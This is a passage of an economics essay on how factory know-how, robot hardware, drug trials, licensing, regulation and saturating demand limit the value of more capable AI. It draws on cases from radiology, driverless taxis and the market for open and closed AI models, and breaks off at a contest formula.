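Some plants lag behind the best because they lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, no bump would be higher than a millimetre. Smith argues that no individual at Zeiss could explain how to make them. The knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among employees, who don't always notice they are using them. He thinks China's lead in refining rare earths rests on similar tricks, built up over four decades.

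Smith proposes recording workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors around the plant. AI would look for patterns in the recordings and suggest small changes, and the plant would keep those that worked. He thinks this could help lagging factories catch up with the leaders much faster.

UPS did something similar without modern AI. Its first routing program produced unusable routes because it ignored habits drivers had learned, such as avoiding a school when the children leave, and ordered deliveries in a way that didn't match how the van was loaded. The developers then spent months building routes by hand to learn what made a good one. They also used past deliveries to limit how far the program could move a customer from their usual place in the order. The revised program worked, which supports Smith's idea that a company can turn unwritten knowledge into data.

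Factory knowledge may be harder to record than routes, because cameras alone would not capture some of it. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report on robots in factories, gives the example of veteran chemical workers who know what a machine's vibration or noise means as soon as they hear it.

Testing the suggestions also takes machine time. If a trial takes four days and analysing the result takes one, instant analysis shortens the cycle only from five days to four. To improve their processes five times faster, as Smith imagines, firms would need either AI that chose trials so well that far fewer were necessary, or enough equipment to run many at once.

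### How fast robots are improving

Humanoid robots could do physical work in buildings designed for people, so a firm might be able to use them without rebuilding its factory. Production is growing quickly from a small base. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that over 38,000 were shipped in the first three quarters, with theme parks, shops and public venues driving most of the latest growth.

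That is about 50,000 a year, compared with over 600,000 conventional industrial robots. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring it to 800,000, but firms' plans are more cautious. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, and only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). But the carmaker BYD planned to deploy over 20,000 in its own factories in 2026, 潮新闻 reports.

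The robots are still slow at delicate work. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that separating two pieces of fabric is difficult because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. In June the head of Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for garment factories, told 潮新闻 that the company's humanoid worked at 20 to 30 per cent of a person's efficiency. A robot working at 25 per cent around the clock would still do three-quarters as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on the robot's price and how often it broke down.

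Reliability outside the factory has improved but remains low. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots from the American company Figure completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks included folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. The difference suggests that recordings of people can greatly improve a robot's performance, as Smith's proposal requires.

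It is less clear how much robots gain from more intelligent general-purpose models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* argues that better models have rarely produced better robots so far. Robots use vision-language models to understand commands and identify objects, and existing models already do this well enough, so this part of the robot's task is close to saturation. But the Foundation thinks sufficiently capable models might speed up progress sharply by controlling robots directly or by improving how developers train them.

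Hardware limits a robot's performance, but there are early signs that today's robots may be well below that limit. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its models became better at robotics through general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve that skill. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Software can also make up for missing hardware. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household tests says that touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far behind cameras. Some robots instead use a wrist camera to estimate force from how their rubber fingers and the object bend, which he says works much better than he expected.

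### Which limits hold for any equipment

The 23 per cent limit in the first example holds only for the plant's existing equipment. A new furnace or a different process could have a lower minimum. Most limits on speed also depend on the method used. Builders can add chemicals that make concrete harden faster, and a railway can carry goods faster than a lorry. The shortage of robots and factories eases over time as firms build more.

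The limits that physical laws place on equipment depend on the job it does. Iron ore contains oxygen, and removing it takes a minimum amount of energy in any furnace. Scrap steel has already been through that step, so a mill that melts scrap can use less energy than the minimum for making steel from ore. Melting scrap has its own minimum, which no design could get below unless it recovered heat from the finished steel.

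## Regulation, licensing and required human approval

Some work needs a regulator's permission or a licensed professional's signature, however well a machine could do it. In Utah, for example, an AI system made by Doctronic helps patients renew existing prescriptions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request. If each check takes two minutes, one practitioner can authorise at most 30 renewals an hour. A more intelligent system might make fewer mistakes, but the practitioner would still have to read and sign every request.

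In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient before renewing a prescription. For example, a recent blood test might show that the dose should change. Whether the clinician's check is worth its cost depends on how many such problems it catches.

### The stages of drug development

A new drug must pass more checks than most products. Developers first choose a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it. Choosing a target has no typical duration, because the idea may rest on decades of academic research. Steven Paul and colleagues, then at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated in 2010 that finding and refining a molecule takes about four and a half years and costs $13.5 million per attempt, and that about half of attempts fail. They allowed another year for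 animal tests, which look for harmful effects before people take the drug.

Phase 1 trials then test safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US, reviews the results.

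*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the averages below from data for 2000 to 2018. The last column is a rough classification and is not from the study.

| Stage | Time until next stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates that go on | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and animal tests | 31 months | $12 million | 68% | Thinking, laboratory work, biology |
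| Phase 1 | 17 months | $7 million | 60% | Biology, safety rules |
| Phase 2 | 27 months | $21 million | 36% | Biology, finding patients |
| Phase 3 | 26 months | $89 million | 66% | Biology, finding patients, rules on proof |
| FDA review | 16 months | $3 million | 88% | Rules, reviewers' thinking |

These times add up to 9.8 years, and only 8.5 per cent of candidates pass every stage. The 31 months for the first stage appear to leave out the early search for a molecule, which would explain why Paul's estimate is longer.

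It is hard to tell how much of the time clinical trials take is due to biology and how much to regulation. If a disease damages the lungs over a year, a trial has to run for at least a year to show whether a drug prevents the damage. The FDA decides how much evidence to require, but a company that wanted to know whether its drug worked would have to run some of these trials anyway.

### How much time instant thinking would save

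Suppose animal tests take up a year of the first stage and AI eliminates the other 19 months. A successful drug would then take 8.2 years instead of 9.8, which is 1.2 times as fast. With Paul's longer estimate for design, the time would fall from 12.7 years to 8.2, or about 1.6 times as fast. As Amdahl's law implies, the steps that AI doesn't speed up soon take up nearly all the time.

This calculation leaves out the candidates that fail. Suppose a company develops one candidate after another until one wins approval, and a failed candidate spends as long in each stage as a successful one. To find the average time per approval, we divide the length of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will eventually win approval, and add the results. For Phase 2 that chance is 21 per cent, so its 27 months become 131. The total for all stages is 58 years. Real companies develop many candidates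 at once, so a company with 58 in progress could expect about one approval a year.

The table shows how this total changes as AI improves. Each row keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Time for a drug that succeeds | Time per approval, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| Today's averages | 9.8 years | 58 years |
| Thinking is instant | 8.2 years | 39 years |
| 85% of candidates pass Phase 1 | 8.2 years | 32 years |
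| Phase 2 success doubles to 72% | 8.2 years | 19 years |
| Every candidate succeeds | 8.2 years | 8.2 years |

Instant thinking alone raises the number of approvals from the same number of candidates by about half. Adding better success rates in Phases 1 and 2 triples the number of approvals. AI can't remove the trials, but it could greatly reduce the time spent on drugs that were never going to work. Companies now spend about $312 million on trials for each approval, including the trials of failed candidates, and they would still spend $117 million if every candidate succeeded.

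### Why trials need so many patients

Part of the delay in Phase 3 comes from the number of patients, which averages about 630 per trial. Suppose 50 per cent of patients recover without a drug and 60 per cent recover with it. In a small trial, chance could easily hide that difference or create one that isn't real. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

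n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

patients, where p and q are the recovery rates without and with the drug. Here n is 384. A more intelligent analyst could lower it somewhat by allowing for differences in patients' age and health, but couldn't remove the chance in who recovers.

A more effective drug needs a much smaller trial. Ninety patients in each group would be enough if the drug raised the recovery rate to 70 per cent instead of 60. In his 2024 essay, Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of trials to the need to evaluate drugs that barely work.

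An effective drug may still have rare side effects. If it causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it before researchers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

Sertkaya and her co-authors suggest that companies could save money with adaptive trials, whose design changes as results come in, and with surrogate end points. A surrogate end point is an early measurement, such as the size of a tumour, that stands in for a later result, such as survival. AI might find better surrogate end points, but researchers would first have to show that they predict patients' health, which can itself take long trials.

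### The record of AI-designed drugs

AI-discovered drugs have so far done unusually well only in Phase 1. In 2024 *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* reported that 80 to 90 per cent of drugs from AI-focused biotech companies succeeded in Phase 1. The usual rate is 40 to 65 per cent, according to HT World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). In Phase 2 the AI-discovered drugs succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, close to the industry average.

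The Phase 2 sample was small. If it had contained ten drugs, for example, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as intended in the body, which depends heavily on its chemistry. Phase 2 also tests whether the target matters in the disease, which existing data may not show.

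The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate for further testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A Phase 1 trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

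Insilico next tested rentosertib in 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that they received one of three doses or a placebo, alongside their usual medicines. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

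McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reported the drug's move to Phase 3 in July 2026. Insilico had chosen the molecule in early 2021, so moving from design to Phase 3 took more than three times as long as the design. At the average pace for Phase 3 and review, approval would come in about 2030.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, against 14 per cent for a rival drug. By the formula above, detecting a gap that large would take about 60 patients in each group. Takeda has results from nearly 3,000 patients, which also gives it a chance of finding rare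 side effects.

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputable. The company Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The tracker, last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

Other drug candidates have failed for familiar reasons. IntuitionLabs lists BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, which didn't work well enough, and Schrödinger's SGR-2921, which the company halted after two treatment-related deaths. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which didn't get beyond an early trial.

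Better science has also failed to make drug development cheaper. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* notes that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research has halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Stricter rules and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs may each explain part of this decline. AI would have to raise success rates in Phase 2 and 3 trials to reverse the trend, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

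### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. A year later, the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published by Works in Progress, reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average that year, 48 per cent more than in 2015. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) found that radiologists were still in demand this November.

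In the Works in Progress article, Deena Mousa attributes this partly to the software. Most programs look for a single finding in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital they weren't tested in. Radiologists also do other work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, so instant interpretation would have made them at most 1.6 times as productive. A reader of the article objected that the study counted teaching, surgical procedures and meals, so the limit is probably higher for a radiologist who mostly reads scans.

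Doctors have also ordered more scans. When US hospitals replaced film with digital images, results came back faster, and scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. The population is ageing too, and Issue Number One (2026) reports that older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else. Waits for an interpretation have more than doubled in a decade, according to Radiology Business' *Hospital CEO ready to replace radiologists with AI* (2026), which suggests that radiologists have little spare capacity.

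Licensing and insurance make it harder to replace a radiologist with software. The FDA lets software assist a doctor if it matches products already on the market, but a program that works alone must also detect and reject scans it can't handle. Some malpractice insurers cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed, so a hospital that relied on software alone might have to pay for the software's mistakes. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, solved this problem by agreeing to cover clinics for the program's errors when they use it as approved.

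Liability also affects how radiologists use the software. AJMC (2026) cites research in which juries were more likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that detected a brain bleed or cancer. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may therefore defer to the software even when it's wrong, which would make the human check less useful.

Some hospital executives think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that AI could replace many radiologists if regulations allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready*. He would let software read mammograms first and have radiologists check only the abnormal ones. Another executive said that when his hospital system's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in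 10,000. That figure doesn't include healthy women the AI wrongly flags.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that readings by AI alone would immediately kill patients. In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America, 68.4 per cent of respondents agreed that AI wasn't ready to read chest X-rays alone. Because radiologists want to protect their jobs and executives want to cut budgets, neither group's opinion is a substitute for a trial in ordinary hospitals.

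An earlier generation of software shows why such trials matter. The FDA approved computer aids for reading mammograms in 1998 after promising tests, and by 2010 doctors were using them for about 74 per cent of US mammograms. But a study of 43 community clinics found that those using the software did 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Today's software is far better, but good test results still don't guarantee better care.

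### Driverless taxis after approval

Driverless taxis spread quickly once regulators allowed them. In August 2023 California let Waymo, a sister company of Google, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it operated commercially in 13 US metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

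Permission matters so much for self-driving cars because a company that uses safety drivers still has to pay them. Better software might prevent accidents, but it saves no wages until the company can remove the driver. Driving is also most of a taxi driver's job, whereas a radiologist has duties besides reading scans. And Waymo runs its own service, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of hospitals and their insurers to accept the risk.

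Human drivers may already be losing work. The data company Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though other changes in the city could also have contributed (reported in Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*).

Even with approval, Waymo is still limited by its need for cars, depots and passengers. Nearly half of the miles it drives in California are now without a passenger. Better driving alone would not reduce that share, though better dispatching might.

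### What approval rules cost and what they prevent

If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, each year of unnecessary delay means 1,000 preventable deaths. Critics of strict regulation argue that officials underestimate this harm because nobody can name the people who would have lived. As AI produces more good drug candidates, the same delay holds up more of them, so the harm from delay grows.

But most of the delay comes before the regulator's review. Abolishing FDA review would shorten development from 9.8 years to 8.4, making it only 1.2 times as fast. Skipping Phase 3 as well would save another 2.2 years, but about a third of the drugs that enter Phase 3 never reach review. Companies drop some of these for commercial reasons, but others are ineffective or harmful, and doctors wouldn't know which ones to avoid. A company can profit from a useless drug as long as patients can't tell it's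 useless, so the private return would exceed the social return.

Some rules waste improvements in capability more directly. Mousa reports that developers who retrain an approved radiology model must get approval again, so the software that hospitals use lags behind the best available. A regulator could instead approve a testing procedure in advance and let developers release any version that passes.

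Governments can also change how fast they decide and what they allow. Takeda's psoriasis drug is under priority review, which should take about six months instead of the average 16. Governors in 22 states had signed 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026, according to Tanner. Some of these rules may lower the limit on what AI can contribute and others may raise it, even if the AI doesn't change.

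New York could test Katz's proposal by letting software clear low-risk mammograms at some hospitals while radiologists still read every mammogram at others, then comparing how many cancers each group missed. The trial would have to be large because missed cancers are rare. Detecting an increase from 3 to 6 missed cancers per 10,000 women would require about 78,000 women in each group, by the formula above.

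## Demand, and when good enough is enough

A machine may have all the permits and equipment it needs and still add little value if customers already have enough of what it makes. A restaurant that wants its menu in French gains nothing from a second translation. Higher quality, like greater quantity, eventually stops adding value. Once the French is correct and diners understand what they are ordering, more elegant wording won't sell more meals.

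A buyer can have enough of a service but still want it done better, or be satisfied with its quality but still want more of it. A patient needs only one diagnosis but would pay for a more accurate one, and so gains from more capable AI. A travel website might be happy with rough translations but want millions of customer reviews translated if the price were low enough, and so gains from cheaper AI.

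### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If the elasticity ε is constant, dividing the price by k multiplies the quantity sold by k^ε and total spending by k^(ε − 1). The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in price.

| Price elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | about a third |
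| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Buyers gain in every row, but when the elasticity is below 1, each further price cut is worth less to them. Suppose a firm spends £1,000 a year on bookkeeping and has an elasticity of 0.5. A tenfold price cut saves it £900 on the bookkeeping it already buys. The firm then buys more, which raises its spending to about £320, so a second tenfold cut saves it only about £285 on that larger amount of bookkeeping.

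### Textiles, steel and cars

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen used the elasticity of demand to explain why automation in the US textile, steel and car industries created factory jobs for decades and then destroyed them. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned only one set of clothes, and they bought far more when the price fell. Textile employment kept growing into the twentieth century before it declined. Steel and cars followed the same pattern later.

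Bessen's explanation is that demand was elastic at first and became inelastic as people's wants were satisfied. Suppose the labour needed to make a shirt halves repeatedly, and the price halves each time.

| Price of a shirt | Shirts a household buys each year | Household's spending |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 1 | £100 |
| £50 | 3 | £150 |
| £25 | 7 | £175 |
| £12.50 | 9 | £112.50 |

Because the price moves with the labour needed, employment rises and falls with spending. The elasticity of demand is about 1.6 for the first price cut and 0.4 for the last, although the technology improved by the same proportion each time. Imports also displaced many textile jobs, but US employment in the industry had started falling well before imports became large.

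If Bessen is right, rapid early growth in the use of a cheap new service is weak evidence of how long the growth will last. For example, a firm that saw spending on shirts rise as the price fell from £100 to £25 would expect the next price cut to raise spending again.

### Computing's share of the economy

The price of computing has been falling for longer than almost any other price, and computing's share of US business income has fallen since the late 1990s. Chad Jones concludes that falling prices have lowered that share more than the spread of computers has raised it.

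The elasticity is therefore probably below 1, but perhaps not far below. If computing had become ten times cheaper relative to other goods since the peak, the fall in its share from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent would imply an elasticity of about 0.84. A hundredfold fall in relative price would imply about 0.92. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for substitution between individual tasks, a tenfold fall in price would have cut the share to less than 1 per cent.

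New uses probably account for much of the difference. People in 2000 had a limited number of spreadsheets to calculate, but they later bought smartphones and streamed films. The share of spending therefore combines satisfied demand for old uses with growing demand for new ones, and we can't tell from it how large either is.

### Baumol's cost disease

When some things become cheap and people have enough of them, spending shifts to whatever stays hard to produce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it with William Bowen in the 1960s. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in 1826, while a factory worker now produces many times as much per hour. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay as factory wages rise, or the musicians will find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods.

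Suppose people spend half their money on things machines make and half on personal care, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them. If the machine-made goods become ten times cheaper, their share of spending falls from 50 to 24 per cent. If they become a hundred times cheaper, it falls to 9 per cent. At that point, halving their cost would save people less than 5 per cent of their budget, compared with 25 per cent at the start.

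US health spending has risen from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 to about 18 per cent. The cost disease is one likely reason, along with an ageing population and new treatments. Jones makes the related point that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. As AI makes some tasks cheap, improving at those tasks becomes less valuable and learning the expensive ones becomes more valuable. A machine that could safely lift and wash patients would save money in a growing part of the economy.

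### Do buyers still pay for better models?

We can test whether returns to capability have saturated by looking at which AI models people buy. If returns had saturated, buyers would switch to cheaper models a few months behind the best. Many of these are open-weight models, which many companies compete to offer because anyone can download and run them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The highest score was 368, by Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

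The older capability is much cheaper. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures reported by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The table compares open models' shares of usage and spending in three sets of data. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* covers US companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) uses data from a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The third set comes from a similar service run by Vercel and is reported by Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

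| Buyers | Date | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| US companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter customers | December 2025 | 31% | not given |
| OpenRouter customers | November 2026 | 73–78% | just over a quarter |
| Vercel customers | August 2026 | 56% | not given |

Open models now account for most usage on the two developer platforms, as we'd expect if many uses no longer needed the best model. But most spending still goes to closed models. The companies in Menlo's data use closed models for four-fifths of their usage, and pay over five times as much per token for them as for open models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result, but on OpenRouter, which sells both kinds of model, open models get most of the usage and closed models get most of the spending.

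Part of the premium for closed models pays for things other than intelligence. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same test scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The tests may have missed real differences in ability, or buyers may have cared about privacy, customer support or a familiar brand. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed developers and found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which it attributes to poor tools for running them. Total spending on closed models therefore overstates what buyers will pay for capability alone.

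Comparing models from the same company is more informative, since they usually come with the same support and privacy terms. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analysed business spending through the payments company Ramp. Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable lines (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up from 67.7 per cent in September. Both companies sell cheaper models, so most of the money came from buyers who had decided that the better ones were worth the higher price.

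Those buyers are a small group. The top 1 per cent of businesses in Ramp's data provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp customers. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. Most of the heaviest spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

### Which uses pay for the frontier

Whether a better model is worth its price depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a task uses a million tokens and costs $0.13 with a typical open model and $0.70 with a closed one. If the open model fails 10 per cent of the time and the closed one 5 per cent, switching to the closed model prevents one failure in every 20 tasks and adds $11.40 to the cost of those 20 tasks. A shop that translates customer reviews loses almost nothing from a bad translation, so it should use the open model. A software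 company whose engineer would need two hours to find a bug should pay for the closed one.

Actual purchases mostly fit this reasoning. Demirer and his co-authors calculated the average capability score of the models that OpenRouter's customers used for each purpose in late 2025. Programming had the highest average (0.51), followed by science (0.47). Trivia (0.37) and translation (0.32) had the lowest. Only a tenth of usage went to models that scored above about 0.6, although models above 0.7 were available.

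Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a website's position in search results, but $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. A website moves up the results only by pushing another down, so customers pay part of this high price to outrank competitors. The low price for legal work is surprising, because legal mistakes can be expensive. Lawyers may be using cheap models to sort large numbers of documents and checking the important ones themselves, but the data don't show this.

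In Ramp's data, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Customer service accounted for 13.3 per cent, up from 0.8 per cent in June. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on faster, cheaper models, since a chatbot doesn't need advanced programming ability to answer questions about late parcels.

The difficulty of a task matters as well as its type. Mozilla estimated that open and closed models can both handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, that only closed models can handle those of 8 to 12 hours, and that neither can handle longer ones. These limits assume a success rate of about half, so they would be lower for a buyer who needs greater reliability. On this estimate, the best model is worth paying extra for mainly on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Open models catch up about four months later, but by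 then closed models can handle longer tasks. Mozilla also found that open and closed models were nearly equal at designing web pages, but in professional office work Claude Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons.

*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, derives a similar division from theory. In its model, people who gain little from AI use the cheap open alternative, people who gain a lot stay with premium models, and the premium supplier cuts prices for those in between. A premium supplier can therefore keep most of its revenue while losing most of the market's volume.

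### Do lower prices raise total spending?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Similarly, lower AI prices could increase total spending on AI if demand were elastic enough. Demirer and his co-authors estimated the elasticity by comparing companies that run the same open model at different prices. A 10 per cent price cut raised a company's sales by about 11 per cent, an elasticity of 1.11. Some of the extra sales came from rivals, partly because OpenRouter automatically sends requests to cheaper suppliers. Total demand for AI must therefore respond less to price, and the researchers concluded that lower prices were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

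Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while the average price fell 84 per cent, so spending grew 8.4-fold. If only the price had changed, the elasticity would be about 2.2. But the models also improved and OpenRouter gained customers, so buyers would probably have used more tokens even at the old prices.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. By November, AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, used 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average request from a person, largely because agents reread their instructions and earlier work at each step. Suppliers charge much less for text they have recently processed, so an agent that reads a file a hundred times raises the token count and lowers the average price per token without doing a hundred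 times as much for its owner.

Demand has recently responded less to lower prices. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives an elasticity measure of 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026 and 1.2 for the fourth quarter up to 16 November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39 per cent but spending didn't rise. This resembles the later stages of Bessen's history, but a few weeks of data aren't enough to tell whether demand is satisfied or companies are tightening their budgets. OpenRouter suggests that customers have become more careful about costs.

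### New goods and new wants

One objection is that people have always found new things to want. Once Americans had enough cloth, they bought cars, and once they had enough cars, they bought computers. On this view, total demand is never satisfied, even though demand for any one product can be, and better AI will create products that nobody yet knows to ask for. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, similarly argues that the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

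AI agents are the best example so far. Menlo reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, overtook human traffic in early February, and has since grown 37-fold. A 2024 survey might have found that most chatbot users were satisfied with the answers they got, but it would have missed this demand because no model could yet work alone for long enough to create it.

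Not every improvement has this effect. Demirer and his co-authors looked for jumps in total usage when companies released major models in 2025 and found almost none. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Users evidently preferred the better model but didn't immediately find much more for it to do. The only release followed by a clear jump was Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap coding model that was not the most capable available.

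Menlo also found that 55 per cent of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets and the rest from money for existing software or staff. This is weaker evidence of new wants than it seems, because a company can create a new budget for an old task.

New wants may also be for things that intelligence does little to produce. People who save money on accountancy and software might spend it on restaurants, live music or houses by the sea. Total demand would keep growing, but this would add little to the value of a more intelligent machine unless the machine could also cook, perform or increase the supply of seaside land. New wants therefore keep returns to intelligence from saturating only if enough of them are for things that intelligence helps to produce.

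### Telling satisfied demand from undiscovered demand

Satisfied and undiscovered demand look the same at first, because in both cases buyers see no reason to pay for a better model. The difference appears once buyers have had time to experiment. Ramp's figures show how quickly a use can appear. Customer service departments accounted for less than 1 per cent of classified spending in June, which could have been mistaken for a sign that they had little use for AI. The later growth revealed demand for more AI, though not necessarily for better AI.

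Researchers could look for undiscovered demand for quality by tracking both total spending and a fixed list of tasks. If companies moved each listed task to a cheaper model soon after one became good enough, demand for quality in those tasks would be satisfied. If their spending on the best models still grew, the growth would have to come from tasks not on the list.

An experiment would be more convincing. An AI company could offer a random half of its business customers its best model at the price of its cheapest for a year, then restore the normal price. If customers already had all the quality they could use, this half would do much the same work as the others and go back to the cheap model. If they had uses for a better model that they hadn't yet discovered, they would find some during the year, and some customers would pay full price to keep them. A year might still be too short. An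 office that received a far faster computer in 1985 would have found little to do with it, because most of what people now do with fast computers depends on the web, which did not exist yet.

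## Competition, where relative ability decides the reward

Competitors can have reason to keep paying for higher quality even when customers already have all they want. Suppose two builders bid for the same contract, and the customer would be happy with either proposal but can accept only one. A slightly better proposal is worth little to the customer but could be worth a great deal to the builder who writes it, because the winner gets the whole contract.

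### The contest formula

Economists model such situations with a contest function, which turns the contestants' abilities or efforts into chances of winning. For two contestants with abilities a and b, the simplest version is

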